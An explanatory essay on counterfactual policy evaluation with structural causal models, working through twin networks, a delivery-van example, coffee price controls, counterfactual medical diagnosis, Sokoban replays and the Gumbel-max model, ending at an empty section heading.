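# Counterfactual policy evaluation for agents whose decision procedures are programs

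## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Counterfactual policy evaluation means estimating how a completed case would have gone if the agent in it had followed a different policy. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does based on what it has observed. The agent may be a doctor, a government or a piece of software. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) take a recorded path, the sequence of states and actions an agent went through, and ask whether different actions would have led to a different outcome. In one example, they ask whether a different dosage at one particular step of sepsis treatment would have spared the patient a bad outcome.

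Records alone do not answer this, because people rarely act at random. Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, use the example of taxation. Governments set taxes in response to various indicators and pressures, so a year of high taxes is likely to differ from a year of low taxes in many other ways. To judge a tax policy, one has to imagine it without the pressures that led to it in the past. This requires a model in which the policy can change while everything that does not depend on it stays the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Buesing and colleagues (2019) with one way of applying such a model to a recorded case, which is to estimate the chance factors from the record, hold that estimate fixed, and run the case again under the other policy.

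Many of the obstacles to counterfactual policy evaluation are about data, but one is a logical problem that arises when the agent is a computer program whose text is among the known facts. Stating this problem properly requires a few definitions.

### The model, and what one may change in it

A structural causal model, a framework due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has four parts. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, they are a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set V of variables whose values the model itself determines; a function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. The function for a variable V_i computes it from some of the other variables in V (its parents, pa_i) and some of the background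 variables:

v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

The arrow marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side sets the value of the left-hand side. Forcing the left-hand side to a different value does not change the right-hand side. Bareinboim and colleagues also assume that no variable affects itself, directly or indirectly, so one can compute the variables in order. Only the background variables are random, and their values together determine every other variable. A full setting u of the background variables therefore describes one complete case, such as one patient or one day, and the probability of an event is the total probability of the settings under which it happens.

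An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function that computes X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(U) unchanged. X no longer depends on its usual causes, but it still affects the variables that depend on it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) also describes a "soft" intervention, which replaces the function with another function instead of a constant. Giving a drug to every patient sets the treatment to a constant, while giving it to every patient under sixty and no one else is a soft intervention, because the treatment still depends on age. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines interventions broadly enough that the new function may take different inputs from the old one.

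Soft interventions matter here because a policy is a function in the model. Everitt and colleagues start from a model in which the decision variable has no function. Choosing a policy π supplies that function and completes the structural causal model. Lally and colleagues write the policy as A_t = π(S_t), meaning that the action at time t is whatever π gives for the state at time t. Ward and colleagues require π to be deterministic. An agent that seems to pick at random meets this requirement if the model gives it a private random seed as another background variable.

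A recorded case already includes the policy that produced it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this differs from the usual models of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error), which leave the action open. Their structural causal model of a clinic has one function for how physicians choose treatments and another for how patients recover. Evaluating another policy means replacing the physicians' function.

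Source code is the text of a program that implements a policy. If the program always halts, its source code determines the policy, because the program returns exactly one output for each observation. Any number of programs can implement the same policy, so the source code can't be recovered from the policy alone. The distinction between source code and policy makes no difference as long as the policy is treated only as a function in a model.

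### Seeing, setting, and looking back

Three questions about X and Y sound much alike in English, and a structural causal model separates them. Bareinboim and colleagues, in the 2021 chapter, use a game with two dice. Someone rolls them and announces only their sum X and their difference Y:

X ← U₁ + U₂, Y ← U₁ − U₂

If the two dice sum to 2, their difference is certain to be zero, because only a double one adds up to 2. This is an example of conditioning, which leaves the functions unchanged and rules out every assignment of the background variables that does not fit the observation.

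Now suppose the announcer decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The first function becomes X ← 2, and the probability that the difference is zero returns to 1/6, its value before any announcement. This is called intervening, and it changes a function without ruling out any dice rolls. In symbols, P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1, while P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6.

Evaluating a counterfactual requires both. We use what happened in this case to narrow down the background variables, then change a function and work out what follows for the assignments that remain. Balke and Pearl illustrate this with a firing squad. A captain signals (C=1) or does not, a rifleman named Bob fires if and only if the captain signals (B ← C), and the prisoner dies if Bob fires or the captain signals, since there are other riflemen (T ← B ∨ C). Suppose Bob fired and the prisoner died, and we ask whether the prisoner would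 have lived if Bob had not fired. Bob's shot shows that the captain signalled. If we replace Bob's function with B ← 0 and keep the signal, the prisoner still dies. Balke and Pearl designed the procedure to block the inference that if Bob had not fired, the captain could not have signalled. That inference is sound when we learn that Bob did not fire, but not when he did fire and we ask what his shot contributed.

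The usual notation for a counterfactual probability is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

The three answers can conflict, as a second example in the 2021 chapter shows. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to some disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and physicians give a drug mostly to people with the symptom. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. Among those who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody, and 40% would survive if the official withheld it from everybody. Survival is higher among those who take the drug because they are more likely to be resistant. The counterfactual answers concern the patients who went without it. About 2% of those who died would have lived had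 they taken the drug, and only about 11% of those who survived would have survived with it. So the physicians were mostly right to withhold the drug from these patients, which nobody could have inferred from either pair of survival rates.

No experiment supplies those last two numbers directly. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out that one cannot take people who have had a treatment and run them again without it. Experiments can therefore leave counterfactuals undetermined. For example, let U be a fair coin and X a switch that someone can set to 0 or 1. In one model Y ← U, so the switch does nothing. In another, Y copies U when X is 0 and reverses it when X is 1. Any experiment on the switch gives the same distribution of results under both models, because Y is 1 half the time at either setting. But under the first model the other setting would have left the observed Y unchanged,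 while under the second it would have reversed Y. Lally and colleagues call the general problem "causal uncertainty": many structural causal models fit the same transition probabilities but disagree about the counterfactuals. Writing down the functions, as in the example that follows, settles the counterfactuals by assumption.

### A van, a forecast and two roads

Each morning, a delivery van has to cross a range of hills by the mountain pass or the valley road. A program, A, reads the weather forecast, then picks the pass if the forecast is clear and the valley road if it is stormy. The van is late if it takes the pass in a storm or the valley road in a traffic jam.

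| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 if there is a storm on the pass | S ← U_S | P(U_S = 1) = 0.3 |
| F | 1 if the forecast says storm, 0 if it says clear | F ← S ⊕ U_F | P(U_F = 1) = 0.2 |
| J | 1 if there is a jam in the valley | J ← U_J | P(U_J = 1) = 0.25 |
| R | the route, pass or valley | R ← π(F) | none |
| L | 1 if the van is late | L ← 1 if (R = pass and S = 1) or (R = valley and J = 1), otherwise 0 | none |

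The sign ⊕ means that F equals S when U_F is 0 and the opposite of S when U_F is 1, so the forecast is wrong on mornings when U_F = 1. The three background variables are independent of one another. Program A implements the policy π_A, with π_A(clear) = pass and π_A(storm) = valley. With two forecasts and two routes, there are four possible policies, and the other three are always taking the pass, always taking the valley, and doing the reverse of π_A.

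All three kinds of question apply to the van. The first is how likely it is to be late, given that someone saw it on the pass. The sighting implies that the forecast said clear, which is some evidence about the weather. The second is how likely it is to be late if the dispatcher sends it over the pass whatever the forecast says. That order gives no evidence about the weather. The third is whether, on a particular morning when the forecast said clear and the van took the pass and arrived late, it would have been on time under the policy of always taking the valley.

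Asking the last question means changing only the line for R. The equations for S, F and J do not contain R or π, so the storm, the forecast and the jam stay as they were that morning. This assumption about the world is open to doubt. If the van itself made jams worse, R would belong in the equation for J. If a forecaster had read program A and adjusted the forecast to suit it, π would belong in the equation for F, and a change of policy could then affect the van's own input.

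Program A might consist of one instruction: if the forecast is "clear", return "pass"; otherwise return "valley". It might instead test for "storm" first, look the answer up in a list, or multiply large numbers for an hour before doing any of these. These programs have different source code but the same policy, so the equations above are the same for all of them.

### When the policy is a program

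A policy written as a table can be changed by replacing one entry, such as "pass" next to "clear" with "valley", and the result is still a valid table. A deterministic program's output can't be changed this way, because its text and input together allow only one output. Program A, given "clear", returns "pass" on every machine that runs it correctly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) asks what other actions such a procedure "could have taken" when it is going to select exactly one, and how to construct a situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something that it does not do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts the same puzzle in symbols, with an agent that wonders what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b. Conditioning on the action fails because an agent that knows it will not take an action gives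 that action probability zero, and conditioning on it then means dividing by zero, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes. Intervening on the line for R still works as arithmetic, but if the model also records that R is what program A returns for this forecast, the new value contradicts a fact that anyone can check by running A.

Jessica Taylor illustrates this problem in decision theory with a story about a robot. The robot studies physics and learns that it is a robot and that its source code is "A". It also believes that it is free to take either of two actions, X or Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates "A" on the observations it had received up to the moment of choice, and the simulation returns X, as it should.

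The robot remembers having been able to take Y and wants to keep that belief. If it could have taken Y, there should be a possible world in which it did, with the same laws of physics, observations and source code. In that world, "A" returns Y on those observations. But the output of "A" on those observations is fixed by computation, like the product of two numbers, and the robot has just seen the result. To describe the world in which it took Y, the robot has to suppose that the calculation it just finished has a different result.

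## How a twin network answers a question about a policy

The robot has trouble evaluating other policies because it must take its own source code as a given fact. When a policy is only a function in a model, we can replace it without contradiction, and a question about another policy has a numerical answer. Pearl's three-step procedure and the twin network both compute that answer, but the twin network avoids the step that requires the most computation.

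### Abduction, action, prediction

Let e be the evidence observed about the case, and let Y be the outcome. The agent followed policy π, and we ask what would have happened under another policy, π′. For each full setting u of the background variables, E(u) is what an observer would have seen under π, and Y_π′(u) is the outcome under π′.

The first step, abduction, updates the probabilities of the background variables on the evidence:

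P(u | e) = P(u) / P(e) if E(u) = e, and 0 otherwise

Every setting that would not have produced the evidence drops out, and dividing by P(e) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. The second step, action, puts π′ in the place of π and leaves the other functions alone. The third step, prediction, runs the changed model on the settings that remain and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the outcome y:

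P(Y_π′ = y | e) = Σ P(u | e), summed over every u with Y_π′(u) = y

Abduction has to come before action because the old policy produced the evidence. If we changed the policy first, we would infer which mornings make the van late under a policy it did not follow.

The van example has three background variables with two values each, so there are eight kinds of morning. The table gives the probability of each kind and the result of each of the four policies on that kind of morning.

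| Storm | Forecast | Jam | Chance | Program A | Always valley | Always pass | Reverse of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | clear | no | 0.42 | pass, on time | on time | on time | on time |
| no | clear | yes | 0.14 | pass, on time | late | on time | late |
| no | storm | no | 0.105 | valley, on time | on time | on time | on time |
| no | storm | yes | 0.035 | valley, late | late | on time | on time |
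| yes | storm | no | 0.18 | valley, on time | on time | late | late |
| yes | storm | yes | 0.06 | valley, late | late | late | late |
| yes | clear | no | 0.045 | pass, late | on time | late | on time |
| yes | clear | yes | 0.015 | pass, late | late | late | late |

Program A is late on four kinds of morning, whose probabilities add up to 0.155. An agent that always takes the valley is late with probability 0.25, and one that always takes the pass is late with probability 0.30. Program A is therefore the best of the three policies on these interventional figures, which are averages over all mornings.

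Now suppose the dispatcher knows only that the van was late on a particular morning. Abduction removes the four kinds of morning on which it was on time and divides the probabilities of the other four by their sum, 0.155, so that 0.035, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.015 become roughly 0.23, 0.39, 0.29 and 0.10. Under a policy of always taking the valley, the van would have been late on three of these four kinds, so its counterfactual probability of being late is (0.035 + 0.06 + 0.015) / 0.155, or about 0.71. Under a policy of always taking the pass, the probability is (0.06 + 0.045 + 0.015) / 0.155, or about 0.77.

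These figures are so much higher than 0.25 and 0.30 because the roads are usually bad on mornings when the van is late. Learning that the van was late raises the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 0.77 and the probability of a jam from 0.25 to 0.71. A van that always takes the valley is late exactly when there is a jam, so its chance of being late is also 0.71.

Program A is late less often overall than a rule of always taking the valley, even though the valley would have been late on only 71% of these mornings. We picked the mornings because program A was late, so no policy could have done worse on them. Always taking the valley would have prevented lateness on mornings with a storm, a clear forecast and no jam, which are 0.045 of all mornings. It would have caused lateness on mornings with good weather, a clear forecast and a jam, which are 0.14. The difference of 0.095 is the gap between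 the valley's overall rate of lateness, 0.25, and program A's, 0.155.

More evidence can change the answer greatly. Suppose the dispatcher also knows that the forecast said clear and that the van took the pass. Only the last two rows of the table fit this evidence, so the probability that the van would have been on time in the valley is 0.045/0.06 = 0.75. A van on the pass gives no evidence about traffic in the valley, so the probability of a jam returns to 0.25.

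### Why abduction is expensive

The van's background variables are independent before we observe anything, so three probabilities are enough to describe them. Once we learn that the van was late, they are no longer independent. If there was no storm on a late morning, there must have been a jam, since nothing else could have delayed the van. On late mornings, the probability of a storm is 0.77 and the probability of a jam is 0.71. Multiplying these gives 0.55 for the probability of both, but the correct figure is 0.075/0.155, or 0.48. We therefore have to store a probability for each combination of values.

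Eight combinations are easy to handle, but the number doubles with each additional two-valued background variable. Thirty independent variables of this kind need only thirty probabilities before the evidence is observed, but a full table of their combinations afterwards has more than a billion entries. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee, 2021) calls this a practical limitation of the three steps.

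Balke and Pearl published an alternative in two 1994 conference papers, *Probabilistic Evaluation of Counterfactual Queries* (put online in 2011) and *Counterfactual Probabilities* (put online in 2013). Their method combines what happened and what would have happened in a single model, so one ordinary probability calculation covers both.

### Building the twin network

We start by copying every variable except the background variables, and mark the copies with a star. Each copy has the same function as its original but takes its inputs from other copies. Writing late(R, S, J) for the rule that decides whether the van is late, we get:

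| Actual morning | Copy |
|---|---|
| S ← U_S | S* ← U_S |
| F ← S ⊕ U_F | F* ← S* ⊕ U_F |
| J ← U_J | J* ← U_J |
| R ← π_A(F) | R* ← π_A(F*) |
| L ← late(R, S, J) | L* ← late(R*, S*, J*) |

The original network and its copy share their background variables. U_S feeds both S and S*, because the question is about the same morning with the same luck. If the copy had its own background variables, it would describe a different morning, and evidence about the actual morning would be irrelevant to it.

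So far the two halves always agree. We next change the copy by replacing R* ← π_A(F*) with R* ← π′(F*). If π′ is the policy of always taking the valley, this becomes R* ← valley, and R* no longer depends on the forecast. Finally, we condition the actual half on the evidence, L = 1, and compute the probability that L* = 1.

A twin network needs two halves because the evidence and the change often contradict each other. *“What if?” in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) gives the example of a road next to a field with a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs only in spring or summer, and the road is slippery if the sprinkler is on or it rains. Someone sees that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and asks whether the road would be slippery with the sprinkler off. In a single model with the sprinkler forced off, the observation that it is on has probability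 zero, so conditioning on it is meaningless. In a twin network, the sprinkler is on in the actual half and off in the changed half. The observation shows that it is spring or summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1, so the answer is 0.1.

Many of the copies turn out to be unnecessary. S and S* have the same function and the same input, so they are equal on every morning, and we can merge them into one variable. After that, F and F* have the same inputs and merge too, as do J and J*. R and R* now both read F, but they apply different policies to it, so they have to stay separate. L and L* stay separate because their routes can differ. Seven variables remain of the ten:

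S ← U_S, F ← S ⊕ U_F, J ← U_J

R ← π_A(F), L ← late(R, S, J)

R* ← π′(F), L* ← late(R*, S, J)

The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* builds the smaller network directly, by giving a second copy only to the changed variable and its descendants (the variables that depend on it, directly or through others). Merging reduces the computation needed and shows exactly what the model holds fixed when the policy changes.

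### Why the two methods agree

One setting u of the background variables determines both halves of the twin network. The probability that the evidence holds in the actual half and Y* = y holds in the changed half is therefore the total probability of the settings that make both true. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(Y* = y | e) = Σ P(u) / P(e), summed over every u with E(u) = e and Y_π′(u) = y

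This is the formula for prediction with P(u | e) written out. Pearl's three steps divide each probability by P(e) and then add. The twin network adds them first, 0.035 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.11, and then divides by 0.155. P(e) is the same in both calculations because nothing in the actual half of the network depends on the changed half, so the new policy can't change the probability of what someone observed. Balke and Pearl use this fact to derive the same formula.

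The order of adding and dividing in a twin network saves memory. The three-step method has to store the updated distribution between abduction and prediction. A twin network puts the evidence and the question into a single calculation, which standard algorithms can carry out by summing out one variable at a time and keeping tables only for the variables that still interact. If each variable depends on only a few others and the connections form few overlapping loops, these tables stay small and the algorithm never has to store the full joint distribution.

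Vlontzos and colleagues cite tests by Graham, Lee and Perov (2019), who found twin networks orders of magnitude faster than the three steps, with orders of magnitude less memory use. The saving depends on the structure of the network, because the intermediate tables can also grow very large in a densely connected one. When the model is small, the three steps have the advantage that one can store the updated distribution once and reuse it for every policy in the comparison.

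### Replacing the whole policy

The policy of always taking the valley ignores its input, so replacing π_A with it is the same as the intervention do(R = valley). The reverse of π_A takes the valley when the forecast is clear and the pass when the forecast says storm, so it can't be written as a single action. To evaluate it, we put its function at R* and keep the dependence on F. The changed van then reads the same forecast as the actual van and responds to it differently.

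Over all mornings, the reverse policy is the worst of the four, with a 0.395 probability of being late. But on the mornings when program A was late, the reverse policy would have been late with a probability of only 0.075/0.155, or 0.48, which is better than always taking the valley or always taking the pass. This is because it always takes the road that program A did not take. When program A was late, its road was bad, so the reverse policy would have been late only if the other road was bad too. Someone who reviewed only program A's failures and chose the policy that would have avoided the most of them would therefore choose the reverse policy.

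A dispatcher might also want to compare two alternatives with each other on the same morning. *Counterfactual Reasoning* and the original method use two scenarios, but *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) notes that a network can hold more than two copies of a variable, and describes an extra yes-or-no variable that is true when several variables have specified values. With one copy of the route variable set to the valley and another set to the pass, the extra variable can identify the late mornings on which exactly one of the two routes would have been on time. Given a late morning, the probability of this is (0.035 + 0.045) / 0.155, or about 0.52. On the other late mornings, both roads were bad and no choice of route would have helped.

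### Fixing the price of coffee

In their 1995 paper, Balke and Pearl applied the three steps to an economic policy. A government controls the price of coffee for the first time. Until then, price and demand have determined each other. With q for household demand for coffee, p for its price and r for the demand for tea, their model is

q = −1.8p + ε_q, p = 0.5q + ε_p, r = p + ε_r

The three ε terms are independent, normally distributed background variables with means of 19, 0 and 3. The numbers are made up for the example. Without price controls, the average price is $5 and the average demand for coffee is 10 units.

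If the government fixes the price at $7, the equation for p becomes p = 7, and expected demand is 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.4 units. An economist who looked up past periods when the price was $7 would expect 9.66 units. The price usually rose that high because people wanted a lot of coffee, so those periods overstate what people would buy if the government set the price.

Suppose we also observe that the demand for tea in the present case is 4 units instead of the usual 8. This suggests that coffee is cheap, which in turn suggests that the underlying demand for coffee is weak. Abduction therefore lowers the expected value of ε_q from 19 to about 17.7. Without price controls, the low price offsets the weak demand, and expected coffee sales are 10.13 units. Fixing the price at $7 removes this offset, so expected sales drop to 5.13 units.

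The expected demand for coffee depends on when the demand for tea is observed. If the demand for tea reaches 4 only after the government has fixed the price, the expected demand for coffee stays at 6.4, because a price set by decree carries no information about how much coffee people want. A twin network therefore puts a tea figure from before the control in the actual half and one from after it in the changed half.

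Balke and Pearl point out that the result can guide present decisions as well as judgements about the past if the disturbance in coffee demand changes slowly. Their policy is a fixed price, so it replaces the equation for p with a number. A policy that raises the price as demand rises would replace it with another equation, and the other steps would stay the same.

### Diagnosing patients

The largest test here comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual diagnosis*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) argue that diagnostic software is wrong to rank diseases by how probable they are given the symptoms, as it usually does. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema ranks high because it is common among elderly smokers, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and a doctor would think of angina instead.

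They propose asking instead how many of the patient's symptoms would go away if one cured the disease and changed nothing else. The expected number is the disease's "expected disablement". A second measure, "expected sufficiency", is the expected number of symptoms that would remain if one removed every cause except that disease. Both measures are counterfactual because the patient has the symptoms in the actual half of the twin network but may not have them in the changed half.

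Richens and colleagues' model has risk factors that cause diseases and diseases that cause symptoms. Each disease the patient has can trigger each of its symptoms but fails to with a fixed probability, and a symptom appears if at least one cause triggers it. Curing one disease can't affect the risk factors, the other diseases or the symptoms that the disease doesn't cause, so the twin network keeps a single copy of each and duplicates only the cured disease and its symptoms. The smaller network matters because the model covers hundreds of diseases, and the researchers describe abduction as intractable at that size.

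The test compared software using these measures with 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Each doctor listed possible diseases for at least 50 of the cases, and the software gave a list of the same length. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true disease. The doctors were correct in 71.40% of cases on average. The software was correct in 72.52% when it ranked diseases by probability and in 77.26% when it ranked them by expected sufficiency. Ranking by expected disablement gave almost the same result as ranking by expected sufficiency.

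Both rankings used the same disease model with the same numbers, so the improvement comes from asking a different question. The counterfactual ranking put the true disease first only 2.5% more often, but when the list was longer than five diseases, it missed the true disease about 30% less often. It improved most on rare diseases, placing the true one higher than the standard ranking did in 32.9% of cases involving very rare diseases.

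These results support using the counterfactual measures to rank diseases. They don't confirm the counterfactual probabilities, because nobody knows which symptoms a given patient would still have had after a cure. The patients were also fictional, written up by doctors who knew the disease in advance. Richens and colleagues all worked for Babylon Health, a company with its own diagnostic software.

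### Using siblings to check a counterfactual

No one can observe what would have happened otherwise, but Vlontzos and colleagues partly got around this problem by using records of twins. They asked whether a child would have died within a year of birth had its birth weight been different, and used the other twin's outcome as the answer.

A deep twin network is a neural network with the structure of a twin network. It has one output for the actual treatment and another for the changed treatment, and it computes both from the same random number, which represents the background variable. To answer a question about a particular case, one draws many random numbers, keeps those for which the first output matches what really happened, and counts how often, among those, the second output has the value in question. Selecting the random numbers this way performs abduction without storing a distribution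 over the background variable.

On the twin records, the network reached an AUC of 86%. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen child who died than to one who survived. Louizos and colleagues (2017) reached 83% without using the sibling's outcome. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute the modest gain of three percentage points to that extra evidence, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. The test is closer to a real check than most, although a twin is a different child who shares much of the background but not all of it.

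### What the method assumes

The method needs the exact functions because different functions can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Merging limits this requirement to the variables that the policy affects. In the van example, the storm, the forecast and the jam are the same in both halves, so we only need the probability of each combination of their values. A different account of how forecasts go wrong would still give 0.71 if it gave the same probabilities for those combinations.

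Even if the functions are unknown, one can compute bounds on a counterfactual probability. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl treat the unknown function itself as the background variable. If A and B each have two values, B can depend on A in only four ways: it can always be 0, always be 1, copy A or reverse it. The data restrict the probabilities of these four functions, and the method finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probability consistent with those restrictions. In their example, Bob attends a party 90% of the time when Ann attends, and stays away 90% of the time when Ann is absent. Given that both are absent tonight, the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had come is between 0.89 and 1.

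The equations must also have exactly one solution for every setting of the background variables, both before and after the change. Kiesel and colleagues assume this in proving that the twin network gives the right answers for ProbLog, a language for logic programs in which some facts hold only with a certain probability. The condition always holds if the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. It can also hold when no such order exists, as when the price of coffee and the demand for it depend on each other, but then someone has to check it.

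Finally, copying the variables requires a complete list of them. The van has five, and they are the same every morning. A program with a loop may run for ten steps on one input and ten thousand on another, and each step can set new values, so there may be no finite list to copy before the program runs.

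## Evaluating another policy on a recorded episode

Unlike the van's program, which makes one decision a day, most agents make many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation in which they make the next. If an episode has a fixed maximum number of steps, the list of variables is finite, so the method for the van also works once every step has a function.

### From a decision process to a structural causal model

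The standard model of such an agent is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time t the world is in a state S_t, which the agent can't see directly. The agent receives an observation O_t, which may include a reward, and chooses an action A_t based on its history H_t, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A POMDP gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities are enough to simulate new episodes, but they don't determine what would have happened in a recorded episode if the agent had followed another policy.

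Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, turn the probabilities into functions by giving every random step its own noise variable, which is a background variable of the model:

S_{t+1} = f_s(S_t, A_t, U_{s,t})

O_t = f_o(S_t, U_{o,t})

A_t = f_π(H_t, U_{a,t})

Each random outcome in an episode can provably be written as a deterministic function of the things it depends on and a noise variable U. One way is to draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, divide that interval into segments whose lengths are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and return the outcome whose segment contains U. The noise variables are independent of each other, and together with the policy they determine the whole episode.

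*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the model to several agents. Each agent has an "information state", a kind of memory, which an additional function updates from the agent's previous memory, last action and new observation. Changing one agent's policy leaves the other agents' functions the same, but it can change their actions by changing what they observe.

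To replay a recorded episode under a new policy π, we infer the noise from the record, replace f_μ (the function for the old policy μ) with f_π, and rerun the episode from the start. The replay matches the record until the two policies first choose different actions. After that, the functions receive the same inferred noise but new states and actions.

Buesing and colleagues also prove that if the model is correct, the average result of these replays over many recorded episodes is the new policy's expected result. In the van example, always taking the valley would have made the van late on 71% of the mornings when program A was late and on about 17% of the others. Weighting these by 0.155 and 0.845 gives 0.25, the valley's overall rate of lateness. Replays can therefore estimate how good a policy is on average without trying it out, as well as answer questions about a single episode.

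### Sokoban with most of the board hidden

Buesing and colleagues tested the second use on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Their boards had 100 tiles and three boxes, and an episode lasted 50 steps. At each step, every tile outside a small window around the player had a 90% chance of looking empty, whatever was on it. The rules of the game involve no chance, and the researchers built the true rules into their model, so only the starting board remained to be learned.

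The usual way to evaluate a policy with a model is to generate new starting boards and run the policy on them. This gave large errors because many of the generated boards were impossible to solve. The counterfactual method instead inferred the starting board from an episode that a random player had already played, then ran the new policy on that board. The error shrank as the inference used more of the episode, from none of it to all 50 steps. With the full episode, the estimates were accurate for all three policies tested, which ranged from almost perfect to almost random.

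They also tried importance sampling, which uses no model and gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Its relative error was above 0.8 for every policy, because a random player hardly ever plays like a skilled one.

"Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search" uses the same replays for training. For each recorded episode, its algorithm infers the board, simulates ten other ways of playing it, and adjusts the policy towards those that scored well. The resulting policies beat those from the same algorithm trained on generated boards, and those from a version that inferred the board from the first observation alone. They also beat those from a method that learned directly from the same amount of experience, but that method did not have the rules.

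The researchers trained the inference network on the true boards, which are rarely available outside a simulation. They warn that poor inference could lead an evaluator to mistake the agent's bad luck for bad decisions and so overrate the alternatives. The counterfactuals were also uncontroversial, because the board and the moves determine everything that happens in Sokoban. If chance affects each transition, even perfect knowledge of the probabilities is not enough to determine what would have happened under another policy.

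### Why data cannot settle the answer

The coin and switch from earlier are the simplest example of the problem. No experiment can distinguish Y = U from Y = X ⊕ U when U is a fair coin. But if we observe X = 0 and Y = 1, the first model implies that Y would still have been 1 had X been 1, and the second implies that it would have been 0.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives a medical example. In a randomised trial of a drug, patients' health is normally distributed at each dose with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and her health was 5, which is 2.8 below the mean. If patients keep their rank at every dose, she would also have been 2.8 below the mean at a dose of 6, with a health of 6.9. But the trial data fit equally well with a model in which doses above 5 reverse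 the ranking, so that the patients who do worst at 4 do best at 6. Under that model, her health at a dose of 6 would have been 12.6.

A larger trial would measure the two means more precisely, but it would never show the same patient at both doses.

### The Gumbel-max model

To choose among the models that fit the data, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a particular function for variables with a finite number of outcomes:

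Y = argmax_j { log P(Y = j | X = x) + g_j }

Each outcome j gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus its own random number g_j, and the outcome with the highest score happens. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by drawing u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing g_j = −log(−log u_j). With this distribution, each outcome has the highest score with exactly its own probability.

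For a counterfactual, we keep the random numbers and change the probabilities. To infer the numbers behind a recorded outcome, we can draw many sets and keep those that produce it, as with the deep twin network. Oberst and Sontag also describe a faster method that samples only sets that produce the outcome.

The model satisfies a condition that they call counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action taken and p′_i its probability under the other action. If i happened, the other action could have led to a different outcome j only if

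p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

The outcome can change from i to j only if the other action raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition because it uses the same random numbers for both actions, so j can replace i as the outcome only if its log-probability rises by more than i's.

Suppose a disease has three outcomes. On drug A, patients get worse with probability 0.5, stay the same with probability 0.2 and recover with probability 0.3. On drug B, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. One possible mechanism places the outcomes on a line from 0 to 1 in the order worse, same, recovered, and draws one uniform number for each patient. The table compares this mechanism with the Gumbel-max model.

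| Outcome on drug A | On drug B, ordered line | On drug B, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| worse | worse 20%, same 80% | worse 20%, same 38%, recovered 42% |
| same | recovered 100% | same 100% |
| recovered | recovered 100% | same 4%, recovered 96% |

Both mechanisms give the correct probabilities for each drug, but they give different counterfactual outcomes for a patient who stayed the same on drug A. On drug B, that patient would certainly have recovered under the ordered line but certainly have stayed the same under Gumbel-max. Stability rules out the switch to recovery because drug B doubles the probability of staying the same but raises the probability of recovery by only two thirds.

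Oberst and Sontag motivate the condition with a case in which an ordered line gives a strange answer. The other action lowers the probability of one outcome from 0.3 to 0.25 and leaves the observed outcome at 0.25, yet the line implies that the outcome that became less likely would have happened instead. If the categories have no natural order, their order on the line is arbitrary, which is a good reason to reject the answer.

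But worse, same and recovered do have an order. If drug B helps everyone a little, the ordered line is right and stability is wrong. The Gumbel-max model also implies that 4% of the patients who recovered on A would have done less well on B, even though B is the better drug. Stability is just as strong an assumption when there are only two outcomes. It then implies that a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would have lived without it. It also implies that a treatment that leaves the rate unchanged has no effect on anyone, which is why it selects Y = U in the coin example. A drug that kills as many people as it saves would violate stability, and no trial could reveal the violation.

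### A policy that looked good and was not

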